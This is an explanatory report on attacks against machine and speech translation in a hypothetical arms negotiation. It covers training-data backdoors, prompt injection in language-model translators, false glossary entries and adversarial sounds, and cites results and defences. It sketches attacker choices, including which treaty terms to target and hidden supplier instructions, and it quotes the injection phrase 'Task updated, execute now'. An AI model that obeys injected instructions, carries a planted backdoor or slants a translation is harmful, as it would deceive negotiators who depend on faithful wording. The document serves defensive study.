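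Numbers were harder to alter than some other words. Wang and colleagues tried ten number changes, such as "13" to "73". Even with 4,096 planted examples, the changes succeeded only 36 percent of the time from Malay into Javanese and 3 percent from Indonesian into English. Translation models get constant practice in copying numbers unchanged. The attack also spread less to other language pairs when the trigger was in a separate alphabet. When the researchers poisoned Tamil–Javanese data with triggers in Tamil script, the attack worked in about 62 percent of translations from Tamil into English, but never from English into Indonesian.

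The researchers used Malay and Javanese as stand-ins for smaller languages because data for those is hard to obtain. A language with fewer texts online would presumably be easier to poison, and fewer people would be able to check the data by hand.

### A sentence that stops early

The attacks described so far add or replace a word. Li, Hu and Luo (2024), in *Data Poisoning Attack on Black-Box Neural Machine Translation to Truncate Translation*, instead trained models to cut translations short. When a rare symbol appeared in the source text, the translation broke off at about that point. With 0.1 percent of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded more than 98 percent of the time in tests on German–English and Mongolian–Chinese. Quality on normal sentences fell by less than one BLEU point. Invisible characters also worked as triggers.

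This attack resembles one of the changes in the arms talks. If the exporter's sentence broke off before "until the inspection is complete", the neighbour's delegate would read "We will suspend deliveries", with no end date. But somebody has to put the symbol into the source text, which is easier for a counterpart who drafts documents than for one who only hears speeches. The attack is also fairly easy to guard against. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a simple search finds invisible characters, so a delegation could remove them before translating. Back-translation would also expose the missing clause.

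### Two defences and their costs

Wang, He and colleagues (2022), in *Foiling Training-Time Attacks on Neural Machine Translation Systems*, tried to remove the poison before training. Their filter matches the corresponding words in each sentence pair, then looks for English words that don't seem to belong. To find them, it uses a language model to check whether the sentence would be more natural without those words or with a more usual translation. If a suspicious match recurs, the filter deletes every sentence pair that contains it. The table gives average results for German to English.

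| What the attacker planted | Poisoned pairs found | Success without the filter | Success with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A phrase, triggered by a nonsense word | 99.7% | 89.0% | 0.0% |
| An extra word beside a name or noun | 78.1% | 89.1% | 20.0% |
| An extra phrase beside a name or noun | 49.2% | 83.0% | 41.3% |
| An extra word, smuggled in through English text | 78.0% | 63.8% | 10.7% |
| One word in place of another | 11.5% | 57.9% | 40.5% |

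The filter was weakest against replaced words, which matter most to a negotiator. A sentence reads better once an added insult is removed, but "stop refugees" reads as smoothly as "help refugees", and "may suspend" as smoothly as "will suspend". For such replacements, only about one in eighteen of the pairs the filter deleted was poisoned. The wrong deletions did no measurable harm to translation quality, because there were only about 300 of them. The larger drawbacks are the computing time, since a language model must score many sentences, and the need for a good language model in the target language, which may not exist for a small language. Results also varied between languages, and when the source language was Czech, the filter found only 2 percent of the pairs with an extra phrase.

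A developer who instead searches the data for names an attacker might choose could still miss planted examples. Wallace and colleagues had shown by 2021 that these examples need not contain the trigger, at least when the attacker has access to the model's parameters.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Defending against Backdoor Attacks in Natural Language Generation*, left the training data alone and checked each sentence as it came in for translation. Their method is a relative of back-translation. The system translates the source sentence *x* into *y*, makes a small change to the source, such as a paraphrase, to get *x*′, and translates that into *y*′. A second model, working in the opposite direction, then estimates how probable each source sentence is, given its translation. The suspicion score is

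|log *p*(*x* | *y*) − log *p*(*x*′ | *y*′)| ÷ length of *x*

If no trigger has affected the translation, a small change to the source should make little difference to this probability. But if the change happens to disable a trigger, the two translations will differ sharply and the score will jump.

On English–German translation, the method caught between 88 and 95 percent of poisoned inputs and wrongly flagged between 3 and 12 percent of normal ones. In a 300-sentence draft treaty, that would mean 9 to 36 false alarms, which a linguist could check in an afternoon. But the test models were heavily poisoned, with one planted example for every two clean ones, and the planted output seems to have been a fixed sentence unrelated to the source. Replacing "will" with "may" would change the score much less. The second model must also be trained on clean data, or it may learn the same false pairing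 and assign the source sentence a high probability.

### What an attacker could target in the arms talks

The depot's name fits the conditions for a successful attack better than anything else in the talks. The name of a newly appointed minister or a village on a ceasefire line would also fit. The training data may contain few or no correct examples of such a name, so a few dozen planted pairs might be enough in a small data set. The name doesn't have to be next to the word that changes. German often puts several words between "help" and "refugees", and the attack on that phrase still worked. However, the exporter's offer doesn't mention the depot, so a backdoor tied to the depot's name would not change that sentence.

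Most treaty wording is hard to poison because words like "shall", "will" and "suspend" occur in far more correct training pairs than the 6,356 that protected "immigrant". But a phrase can be rare even if each of its words is common, which made "help refugees" vulnerable. Terms that negotiators coin for one agreement, such as "interim inspection zone", are vulnerable for the same reason.

A weapon's designation would make a good trigger because it is rare and tends to look the same in both languages. Altering the designation itself would work poorly, because models learn to copy numbers and a delegate can compare the digits in two documents without knowing the other language, provided that both use the same numerals. An attacker would do better to leave the designation unchanged and add a word beside it, such as "obsolete" or "nuclear-capable".

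An attacker's choice of language may matter as much as the choice of word. A neighbouring country whose language has little text online is more exposed, and if the model also covers related languages, an attacker can plant text in those too. Governments are well placed to do this because they already publish official pages in several languages, and developers are likely to welcome these as training data.

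An attacker has to plant poisoned examples before the developer collects the training data, often long before the talks, and can't be sure that the developer will use them. A name that first comes up during the negotiation is safe until the next round of training, unless the side that introduced it had already planted examples containing it.

A saboteur whose attack worked 20 percent of the time could not count on it to change one crucial sentence. If a document named the depot in ten sentences, and each had an independent 20 percent chance of being mistranslated, the chance of at least one false translation would be about 90 percent. But the other sentences would mostly be right, and a careful reader might notice the inconsistency.

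A delegation that trains or fine-tunes its own system can make the attack even harder by having its linguists write correct translations for the names and coined terms in the talks. Xu and colleagues recommend this for sensitive phrases, especially those that are rare in the data. A delegation that uses a commercial service can't retrain the model, so it has to test the finished model or compare its output with another system's.

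### What later systems changed

All these experiments used dedicated translation models. Wang and colleagues left out large language models in 2024 partly because they still translated many small languages worse than dedicated systems did. Language models have since overtaken dedicated systems in many tests, and they learn mostly from text without paired translations. Their training data contains far more correct uses of common words, which should make those words harder to poison, but a depot that few people have written about will still rarely appear in any training data.

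Researchers have also begun poisoning language models themselves. *Char-mander Use mBackdoor!* (2025) examines backdoors that cross from one language to another. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) cites work by Souly and colleagues (2025), who found that the number of planted examples needed stays nearly constant as language models grow. If that also holds for translation, a larger training set will not by itself protect a rare name.

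## Language models as translators, 2023 to 2026

Unlike a dedicated translation model, a large language model can follow instructions about how to translate. A delegation can ask it to keep a formal tone, follow the wording of an earlier ceasefire agreement and leave a depot's name untranslated. By 2023, general models could compete with dedicated systems at translating between widely used languages, according to a comparison cited in *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (Sun and Miceli-Barone, 2024). Google moved its Translate service to its Gemini language models in late 2025, according to The Decoder's *The new Gemini-based Google Translate can be hacked with simple words*.

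*Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) tests how well models meet such requests. Models translate English sentences with and without an instruction about tone, style and context, and another model marks the errors. Users can also attach reference material, such as a glossary or earlier correspondence, or have software find relevant entries and add them to the request. This lets the model use terms that were not in its training data.

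Most sentences also have several acceptable translations. The neighbour's language might have one verb for "suspend" that sounds neutral and another that suggests a punishment, and both would pass an accuracy check. The request, the reference material and the training all influence which verb the model picks.

Models differ in how closely they follow instructions. *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* found that Tower, a language model fine-tuned for translation, kept to its own style whatever guidelines it received. The study's small general-purpose Llama model refused more requests when given guidelines (up to 8 percent on two test sets), probably because they included an instruction to preserve swearing. A model like Tower is harder for a delegation to adjust but may also be harder for an outsider to redirect.

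### Instructions inside the source text

A model that takes requests may also carry out one that somebody has put in the source text, which is how prompt injection works.

Sun and Miceli-Barone took 817 English questions and their translations into German, French, Romanian and Russian, and put a sentence before each one telling the model to answer the question instead of translating it. They then counted how many outputs ended in a question mark, as a translated question should. This measure is crude, but the standard BLEU score was worse. For a question about films banned in Australia, a good translation scored 23. An output that answered the question by saying there were no such films scored 39, because it shared a longer unbroken run of words with the reference translation.

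The models came from six families and ranged from 61 million to 175 billion weights. Larger models mostly did better on ordinary questions, but some did worse than smaller ones when the sentence was added. When GPT-3 and InstructGPT models translated from English into German or French, the middle sizes resisted best and the largest did much worse, probably because models that are better at following instructions are also better at following the wrong ones. But training and prompting evidently mattered as well as size. Two later OpenAI models, as big as the largest of these, resisted well, and a single example of a correct translation in the prompt was enough to stop larger Llama 2 models from doing worse.

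The added sentence also disrupted the models more when they translated from English, their strongest language. With it, they translated 49 percent of the English questions as questions in German, compared with 63 percent from German to English.

Later that year the same researchers ran a wider test on systems entered in WMT, an annual translation contest. *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation* (Miceli-Barone and Sun, 2024) compared direct commands with a subtler attack, in which the source text contains what looks like a finished translation followed by a new task. The table gives the share of outputs that a GPT-4 model classed as answers.

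| Kind of system | Ordinary question | Direct command | Fake finished translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General language models | 6% | 46% | 39% |
| Language models fine-tuned for translation | 6% | 26% | 31% |
| Commercial online services | 7% | 14% | 32% |
| Other designs | 6% | 22% | 30% |

Miceli-Barone and Sun concluded from a broader set of measures that the commercial services were the most robust, followed by the models fine-tuned for translation. The commercial services had a large advantage against a direct command but only a small one against the fake translation. Their performance also fell the most when the attack was in English and the system was set to translate from Czech or Japanese.

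### Google Translate answers back

By February 2026 users had found that the new Google Translate could also be made to answer questions instead of translating them. *Prompt injection in Google Translate reveals base model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes tests on 7 February in which the author typed a question in Chinese and added an English sentence asking for an answer. Google Translate gave the capital of France as Paris and described the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. The result depended on the exact wording, and one question worked only about half the time. Some readers could not reproduce it. One reader got an answer in a desktop browser but an ordinary translation when the browser identified itself as a phone.

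According to Android Authority's *People are getting Google Translate to chat instead of translate* (2026), the flaw affected only Google Translate's new Advanced mode, and users could avoid it by switching to Classic. Google had not commented. For a delegation, the variation between devices matters as much as the flaw, because a test on the office computer may not cover the model a delegate's phone uses.

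Delegates would notice if a model answered a question instead of translating it. They would find it much harder to notice if the model followed an instruction to weaken every promise in a document, but the experiments with questions don't show how often a model would do that.

### Stronger instructions help, but less with translation

Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, tested six open models on four tasks, with six versions of the developer's instructions. They scored resistance to injected instructions from 0 to 1, and the scores closely tracked how often attacks failed. Translation scored lowest, at 0.27 with the plainest instructions and 0.49 with the strongest, compared with 0.62 and 0.83 for answering questions about a passage. This suggests that about half of the attacks on translation would have succeeded even with the strongest instructions. Qin and colleagues suspect that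 a model asked to reproduce a text faithfully is more likely to act on what the text contains.

The strongest developer instructions repeated the task after the source text and included an explicit safety warning. Marking where the source text began and ended did not help reliably. Larger models gained the most from strong instructions. The largest, with 32 billion weights, went from the easiest of the six models to redirect to the hardest, as its average score over the four tasks rose from 0.21 to 0.84. The average for a model with 0.6 billion weights rose only from 0.42 to 0.52.

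A delegation could also screen documents for injected instructions before translating them. Qin and colleagues measured how much attention a model gave to the developer's instructions and how much to the source text, and used this to detect injected instructions almost perfectly. Tools that read only the text made more mistakes. The method requires access to the model's internal activity, which customers of a commercial service don't have. It also performed worse when an attacker designed the injection to evade it. In the hardest such test, on a different task, 24 percent of attacks still succeeded. A treaty draft might cause more false alarms than ordinary prose because it is full of orders addressed to the parties.

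### A false entry in the glossary

Reference material can mislead a model without containing any command. *Exposing the Cracks* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with idioms, which a model often can't translate correctly unless it knows what they mean. The test used 200 sentences for each of ten language pairs. Eight pairs were into English, from Hindi, Persian, Finnish, Japanese, French, Korean, Russian and German, and two were from English into Persian and German. With each sentence, the model received either a correct explanation of the idiom or one that had been corrupted in one of four ways.

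The table shows the notes for a Finnish idiom and the average results for Qwen3-8B, a fairly small Chinese model that can translate directly or write out its reasoning first. A score of 3 means the translation conveyed the idiom's meaning perfectly, and 0 means it conveyed the opposite.

| Note supplied | Example | Direct | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Correct meaning | "down the drain" | 2.3 | 2.3 |
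| Correct meaning, words out of order | "drain the down" | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Literal translation | "to Kankkula's well" | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Literal translation, one noun changed | "to Kankkula's house" | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Opposite meaning | "to good use" | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The model coped with jumbled words but tended to accept a false meaning, and reasoning strengthened this tendency. For a French sentence meaning "I have goosebumps", the note defined the idiom as "to feel indifferent". The model identified the contradiction in its written reasoning but concluded that it had to follow the note. Sun and colleagues also found that a smaller Qwen model became more certain of its wording when the note was wrong, so a delegation could not rely on a drop in confidence to reveal the error.

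COMET, a widely used score that compares a translation with a correct one, barely changed. Qwen3-8B averaged 68.5 without a note and 68.2 with a note giving the opposite of the idiom's meaning, although many of the translations made with that note reversed the idiom.

Larger commercial models can also be misled. Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in 2025, scored 2.4 on French idioms without a note and 1.2 with a note giving the opposite meaning. Newer models may do better, but the reasoning results make that uncertain. Models relied more on the notes for languages with less training data. Qwen models, for example, adopted the supplied meaning more often for Hindi than for French or German, whether it was right or wrong.

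Treaties contain few idioms but many specialised terms. Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment with terminology and one of the Qwen models. The average score for German into English fell from 2.2 without a note to 1.3 with a note giving the opposite meaning, and the score for English into Czech fell from 2.3 to 1.2. In the arms talks, a glossary that gave the neighbour's word for "end" as the translation of "suspend" could change the exporter's offer in every draft.

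Training can make a model less likely to follow false notes, but it can also weaken the model's use of correct ones. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on examples that paired false notes with correct translations. Its score on French idioms rose from 0.7 to 1.8 when the notes gave the opposite meaning, but fell from 2.5 to 2.2 when the notes were correct, because the model had learned to rely less on any note. This drop was larger for Hindi, where the model depended most on the notes.

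### Two hundred and fifty documents

In October 2025 Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The attack worked even on the largest model, which had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, so that poisoned documents made up a far lower share of its data.

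The planted behaviour was to produce random text when the trigger appeared. This is easy to measure and could disrupt a meeting, but it would not deceive a negotiator. It is also probably easier to plant than a false translation, because a made-up trigger has no normal meaning for the model to unlearn. Correct examples of a real word help protect its translation, as they did in dedicated translation models. The figure of 250 documents is therefore not an estimate of how many it would take to plant a mistranslation.

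### Backdoors that cross languages

*TUBA*, a study of multilingual models, tested whether a backdoor taught in one language also works in others. The researchers used 5,000 examples in each of twelve languages to teach a model to follow instructions, and poisoned a fifth of those in one language, or 1.7 percent of the total. The trigger was an ordinary sentence, translated into each language for testing, and the planted response was a short hateful phrase.

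In BLOOM, an open model with 7.1 billion weights, the backdoor worked nearly every time in the poisoned language. How far it spread was uneven:

- Poisoning Chinese made it work 74 percent of the time in English and 50 percent in Vietnamese.
- Poisoning Japanese made it work 82 percent of the time in Korean but hardly at all in English.
- Poisoning German had almost no effect on any other language.
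- Poisoning both Portuguese and Vietnamese made it work at least 98 percent of the time in English, Spanish, French, Russian and Chinese, but almost never in German or Thai.

The attack also worked on GPT-4o, a commercial OpenAI model that customers could fine-tune with their own data, with an average success rate of 99 percent across 26 languages. Other versions of the attack made models refuse reasonable requests or insert a brand name, but none planted a mistranslation.

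If the neighbour's delegation fine-tunes a model on material in several languages, somebody therefore has to check all of that material, not just the part in the delegation's own language. This includes material in languages that have nothing to do with the talks and for which the delegation has no linguist.

### Slant without an attacker

So far, few studies have directly measured political slant in translation, and most cover a single conflict or a handful of languages. Besides the study of a civil-society document in Russian and Ukrainian, Gorovaia and colleagues cite Levit and colleagues (2025), who found that translations from Hebrew into English leaned politically left and translations from English into Hebrew leaned right, though the effect was not consistent across models.

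In their recipe experiment, Gorovaia and colleagues compared models from American, Chinese and French developers. When the prompt asked for the language of an "enemy" or "aggressor", no model defaulted to the language of its developer's country. The four Chinese models made similar choices. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked which language the user meant more often than the others, as a careful human translator would.

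More researchers have measured slant in models' answers than in their translations, but those results are only indirect evidence about translation, where the source text limits what a model can write. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models' responses to statements about US-China tensions in English and Mandarin. It paired each statement with its reverse, so that a model that agreed with everything would not appear biased. The developer's country, the language and the issue had roughly equal effects. Every model, including the American ones, leaned more towards China in Mandarin than in English.

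Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, found that language had a much larger effect. They had 11 models from five countries write about 74,000 passages on 14 social and political topics in 16 languages, and measured where each model's supposedly neutral passages fell between its arguments for and against. The language of the prompt explained about five times as much of the variation as the choice of model. The two studies do not necessarily conflict, because a developer's country probably matters more when the questions are about a dispute involving that country.

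If translations follow the same pattern, switching from a Chinese model to an American one would remove only part of the slant, because the talks would still be in the same languages. The effect would be most likely where a translator has a real choice, such as between two names for a disputed island. Gorovaia and colleagues cite 2024 research in which models asked about disputed territory tended to support the country whose language the question was in.

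The company that hosts a model can also affect its answers. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) put 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and to several others. DeepSeek-R1's answers differed markedly from the rest, but those of a version hosted on Amazon's cloud service did not. Neither version stood out on sensitive American subjects. Most of the comparison models were Western, so the test measured how much a model's answers differed from those of Western models, not how neutral they were. Even so, a delegation that has tested a model on one service should test it again before using it on another.

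A slant can also be deliberate. *OPBACKDOOR* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can make translation models favour a named product through defensible word choices that other language models, used as inspectors, rarely flag. The diplomatic equivalent would be making one government's statements sound slightly colder than another's. A linguist who checked a single sentence could conclude only that the wording was acceptable.

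### What a counterpart could use

A counterpart can try prompt injection without access to the supplier. The exporter could send the neighbour's delegate a draft with an instruction in tiny or invisible type. But the exporter doesn't know which model she uses or what instructions protect it, and a failed attempt might show up in the translation. The instruction also stays in the file, where anyone who extracts the full text can find it, and the exporter would have a hard time explaining it away. The neighbour can reduce the risk by translating only the visible text and starting a new conversation for each document, so that an instruction in one can't affect the next.

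A false glossary entry is more practical for the exporter than prompt injection. Delegations have good reasons to exchange lists of terms, and a wrong entry can pass as a mistake or an honest disagreement about a word. The evidence that it would work is also stronger, since the glossary experiments measured changes of meaning, while the best-known injection tests measured whether a model answered a question. A linguist can read a few hundred entries in a day, so a delegation that has one can easily defend itself. Delegations are more exposed when they work in a small language, because they are less likely to have a linguist and the model depends more on the glossary.

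A host government could offer all the delegations a free translation service whose slant favors the host. There would be no tampering to discover, but the host could not aim the slant at a particular clause.

A backdoor takes more preparation, because a counterpart has to get poisoned text into the training or fine-tuning data. The supplier hardly needs one, because companies that run language models usually put their own standing instructions before the user's request, where the user can't see them. The supplier could add a sentence telling the model to translate promises more vaguely whenever a certain customer mentions the depot, then delete it when the talks ended. A delegation can rule out such hidden instructions by running an open model on its own computers, but it then has to trust whoever trained the model and supplied the file.

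## Attacks through sound on speech translation, 2025 to 2026

A delegation can strip hidden text from a document before translating it, but speech is harder to clean. A microphone picks up other voices, music and noise along with the speaker, and anyone close enough can add more sound. The effects an added sound can have depend partly on how the system turns speech into a translation.

### Where errors enter

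Many speech translators are chains of three models. A speech recogniser transcribes the speaker's words, a second model translates the text, and a third reads the translation aloud. Researchers built such chains in the 1990s, and they remain widely used because they are modular, according to *Timbre-Aware LLM-based Direct Speech-to-Speech Translation Extendable to Multiple Language Pairs* (2026). Other systems use a single network that translates the sound without transcribing it, though some still need a separate model to produce the voice. The newest include speech language models, which are large language models with an audio encoder that turns sound into lists of numbers.

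In a chain, the translation model has no access to the sound, so it can't detect the recogniser's mistakes. If the recogniser misses "until the inspection is complete", the translation will accurately convey the offer without that condition. A single network avoids that handover, but the exporter's delegate loses the transcript in his own language that a chain can give him to check, and gets only a translation he can't understand.

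Neither chains nor speech language models are clearly safer in a noisy room. *Hearing to Translate* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, 2025) compared 22 systems and found chains the most reliable overall. When other people were talking in the background, every system's quality score fell by at least 38 percent. All but one of the speech language models handled noise at least as well as the other designs. Recognisers in chains often invented text, which the language models passed on or made worse. On tasks other than translation, *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) found that chains handled noise better. With background voices as loud as the speaker, the accuracy of Google's Gemini at judging whether a sentence was positive or negative fell by 10.2 points, compared with 2.6 for a chain built on Whisper, OpenAI's open recogniser.

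Speech translation systems often get names wrong even without noise. On speeches from the European Parliament, the systems Papi and colleagues listed as the best of each design got 61 to 75 percent of names exactly right. A wrong name for the depot would therefore be weak evidence of an attack.

### Planting an insult

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks*, described what they believed were the first adversarial attacks on speech translation models. They attacked NVIDIA's Canary and four versions of Meta's Seamless. Each model is a single network. The attack requires access to the model's internals, which is easy to get because both developers have published the weights.

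The attacker takes a recording *x* and looks for a sound *δ* to add to it, so that the model outputs a chosen sentence, such as "Shame on you." A program calculates

*L*(*δ*) = −Σ log *p*(*t*ₘ | *x* + *δ*, earlier words)

where *t*ₘ is each successive word of the chosen sentence. The lower *L* is, the more probable the insult has become as a translation. The model's internals show how each small change to *δ* would affect *L*, so the program can keep adjusting the sound until the insult comes out. To attack several output languages at once, it adds up their values of *L*. Liu and colleagues capped the strength of the added sound and kept it between 1 and 4 kHz, to avoid very high and very low frequencies.

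The five target sentences were all hostile: "Are you insane?", "Shame on you", "You make me sick", a demand to know who the listener thought he was talking to, and an order to stop wasting the speaker's time. Each setting had sixty trials, which combined the five targets with recordings of two speakers in each of six languages. A trial succeeded if the output was close enough in meaning to the target, even if the wording differed. The table gives the results for the Seamless Large model with English output.

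| Cap on the added sound | Successes | Sound quality (PESQ) | Sound quality with random noise of the same strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59 of 60 | 1.14 | 1.07 |
| 0.1 | 52 of 60 | 1.41 | 1.45 |
| 0.01 | 32 of 60 | 2.37 | 2.66 |

Liu and colleagues' own measurements don't support their claim that such changes are "undetectable to human listeners". Even at the weakest setting, the altered speech scored well below clean speech on PESQ, an automatic measure of speech quality that runs from about 1 to 4.5. At the two weaker settings, the attack also damaged the speech slightly more than random noise did, although it preserved the character of the speaker's voice better.

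Twenty listeners also rated the altered speech on a scale from incomprehensible to excellent. Liu and colleagues report that at the middle setting, most of the added sounds did not seriously affect how well people understood the content. But nobody asked the listeners whether they had noticed anything odd, and a delegate could understand a speaker and still hear the added sound.

### One sound, several languages

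A sound designed to produce an insult in English sometimes produced it in other languages too. At the middle setting, it worked in 14 of 60 trials with Italian output and 30 of 60 with French. When Liu and colleagues designed a sound for English, Mandarin, German and French together, it also worked in 53 trials in Italian and 55 in Spanish, which they had not targeted. The speaker's language made little difference. At a conference where one system translates for several delegations, a single altered recording could therefore insult most of them at once.

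Canary was harder to attack through English alone, with 4 successes in 10 at the middle setting, but designing the sound for all four of its languages raised this to 10 in 10. Attacks were also more effective when they switched to the translation model's usual wording. Seamless, for example, tended to turn "Are you insane?" into "Are you crazy?" when it translated the sentence through several languages.

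### Music through a loudspeaker

The second attack uses generated music and needs no recording of the speaker. Liu and colleagues noticed that the models translated pure music into sentences, as if it were speech. They adjusted the starting noise, chords and beat in a music generator until the model translated the resulting piece as a chosen sentence. In tests on Seamless Large with ten target sentences, the attack worked for all ten in Mandarin, nine each in English and Spanish, eight each in German and French, and six in Italian. Techno, classical and orchestral pieces all worked to some extent.

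Listeners gave the music high ratings, which Liu and colleagues again took as a sign that it was imperceptible, but the scale measured how unpleasant the music was, not whether listeners could hear it. Everyone in a room would hear it but would have no reason to connect it with the translation.

Liu and colleagues also played the music in a small room, using an ordinary loudspeaker 50 centimetres from a microphone or a phone. To prepare for this, they had simulated echoes and mixed in recorded speech while generating the music. It worked in 25 to 38 of 60 trials per language on Seamless and 27 to 47 on Canary. Each set of 60 trials used only six pieces, played repeatedly. They did not test altered speech over the loudspeaker, and their results don't show how well the music would work from the far end of a conference table.

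### Attacks that need less access

*Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (2025) describes an attack that requires access only to a model's audio encoder. Many deployed models reuse the same open encoder. Three of the six speech language models that Papi and colleagues tested used Whisper's encoder. Keeping the name of its translation system secret may therefore protect a delegation less than it expects.

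Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, attacked speech recognisers without access to them. They altered the numbers that an encoder extracts from speech, rather than adding noise, and then rebuilt the speech from those numbers. They designed the changes using a small Whisper model, but the altered speech also caused word error rates of 53 percent in a large Whisper model and about 40 percent in two recognisers of another design. When 100 sentences were played through a loudspeaker and re-recorded on phones, the word error rate was 78 percent, compared with 7 percent for unaltered speech.

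The evidence that people would not notice the changes is much better here. Ten listeners compared original and altered clips and could not tell them apart in 86 percent of pairs. When they transcribed the altered speech, they got only about 5 percent of the words wrong. But the attack scrambles the transcript into words the attacker cannot choose. It also needs a recording and about ten seconds of computing per sentence, so it suits a video message better than live speech.

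An attacker could play a reusable sound before anyone speaks. *Controlling Whisper* (2024) describes a short sound that, placed before speech, makes Whisper translate when its task is to transcribe. Another such sound stops Whisper from producing a transcript. In Liao and colleagues' tests, it raised the word error rate to 99.5 percent, but a simple filter that removed high frequencies reduced the rate to 7.5 percent. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) studies how to suppress only part of a transcript. This would be more useful against a negotiator, who would notice a missing clause less quickly than silence.

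An attacker can also add a second voice. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Piggybacking on Perception*, tested 11 voice assistants that can carry out tasks, without using their internals. While a user spoke, a disguised voice gave a different instruction, often introduced with a phrase such as "Task updated, execute now". On average, the assistants followed the second voice 82 percent of the time when it was shifted to ultrasound, 72 percent when it spoke a foreign language and 6 percent when it whispered. Gemini 3 Pro was the easiest to redirect, following the second voice 69 percent of the time across all ten methods, apparently because it was better at recognizing faint or distorted speech. In physical tests, ultrasound weakened quickly with distance, while foreign speech and other audible methods held up better.

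None of these assistants was translating, so the percentages don't apply directly to translation systems. A translation system might be vulnerable in another way, because it translates whatever speech it receives. A second voice might not need to give a command if the system treats its words as part of the delegate's sentence.

### Filters, microphones and a second recogniser

Processing the sound before translation disrupts many attacks. Liu, Wu and colleagues tested five simple processing methods on Seamless Large with English output, using the middle setting for altered speech.

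| Processing | Altered speech | Music |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52 of 60 | 9 of 10 |
| Adding faint noise | 45 of 60 | 7 of 10 |
| Removing frequencies above 6 kHz | 35 of 60 | 8 of 10 |
| MP3 compression | 27 of 60 | 8 of 10 |
| Resampling at 12 kHz | 21 of 60 | 4 of 10 |
| Reducing the sound to 8 bits | 12 of 60 | 4 of 10 |

Stopping the insult did not restore the speaker's original meaning. On a scale where identical sentences score 1, the translations' average similarity to it never rose above 0.14. The neighbour's delegate is still better off, because she is more likely to ask for a repetition if she hears nonsense than if she hears a fluent insult. An attacker who knew which filter she used could design the sound to allow for it, much as Liu, Wu and colleagues allowed for echoes.

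Four defences, including a high-frequency filter, a purification model and a voting method, did little against the rebuilt speech. Liao and colleagues still measured word error rates of 57 to 79 percent after applying them.

Another defence, described in *Piggybacking on Perception*, looks for a second speaker. It separates overlapping voices, checks whether they belong to the same person and blocks the input if the second voice says something meaningful. It cut the success rate of attacks using foreign speech from 72 to 29 percent. It wrongly blocked at most 1 percent of harmless requests on a bus or a busy street, but 35 percent with recorded noise from a small meeting room where several people were talking. A negotiation sounds like that whenever advisers confer, and blocking about a third of sentences would make translation unworkable. The method is also less reliable if the attacker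 plays back the speaker's own voice.

Several microphones together can distinguish a person from a loudspeaker, because the sound reaches each of them slightly differently. *Your Microphone Array Retains Your Identity* (2025) uses those differences to detect playback, though its results varied with the playback device. This would help against a phone hidden among the papers on the table, but it would not work for a delegate who joins by video, since his real voice also comes out of a loudspeaker. A system could instead compare the sound with his lip movements, a method that *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (2025) includes in its survey.

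A delegation could also give its speaker a second microphone, worn close to the mouth and connected to a recogniser with a different encoder. His voice would be much louder there than any sound aimed at the microphone on the table. If the two transcripts disagreed, an assistant could stop the translation and ask him to repeat the sentence. The check is useful even if both recognisers make mistakes, as long as they make different ones. But it would not catch errors in the translation itself.

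### In the meeting room

The host has the best opportunity to interfere, because it usually controls the room's microphones, loudspeakers and cables. It could alter the sound before it reaches the translation system, and nobody in the room would hear the change. A member of the other delegation could play sound from a phone left within half a metre of a microphone, and a remote participant could play it into the call. Music would be conspicuous during formal talks, but not at a reception where delegates speak through a translation app.

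If one of these attacks worked, the exporter's offer might reach the neighbour's delegate as "You make me sick." She would probably suspect the translation, because she could see the speaker calmly reading from his notes and the sentence has nothing to do with inspections. After a morning of bitter talks, she might believe it, as the Israeli police believed Facebook's mistranslation of a greeting in 2017. Even then, an adviser who knew a little of the exporter's language could probably tell her that the speaker hadn't said that.

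The false refusal, "We will not suspend deliveries", would be far more dangerous because it fits the conversation and the speaker's calm manner. A changed number, such as thirty days instead of thirteen, would be just as plausible.

Liu, Wu and colleagues did not test changes of this kind. In a recording, they might be easier to produce than an insult, because the attacker has to change only a word or two of the probable translation. In live speech, however, the added sound would have to affect the right word at the right moment and leave the rest alone, which a piece of music that always produces the same sentence can't do. Researchers would also need a stricter measure of success, since two sentences that differ only in a "not" can score as very similar.

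Speakers can make such changes harder to hide. The exporter's delegate could hold up a card showing the number of days in figures, or state his commitment twice in different words: "We will suspend deliveries until the inspection is complete. No shipment will leave before then." An attacker who reversed only the first sentence would leave a contradiction that the neighbour's delegate could notice in her own language.

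## Where machine translation is used in diplomacy, armed forces and business, 2024 to 2026

An attack through a loudspeaker works only if a machine is interpreting live speech. People still do most of the interpreting in high-level talks, but machines translate more and more of the documents related to the talks. A false translation could therefore reach a delegation before it leaves home, in the articles, letters and drafts its advisers use to work out what the other side wants.

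### Foreign ministries

The US State Department's in-house chatbot, StateChat, runs on technology from Palantir and Microsoft, according to Reuters' *US State Department cable says agency using AI* (2025). Staff use it for translation and other tasks, according to Briefly's *State Department hopes to use agentic AI to assist employee tasks*. The chatbot reached 62,000 employees in two years, the federal fund that paid for the department's AI programme says in *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work*. That figure covers all uses, and translation may be a small part of them. The Belfer Center's *AI Powered Diplomacy* (2025) reports that diplomats also use AI to draft bilateral agreements.

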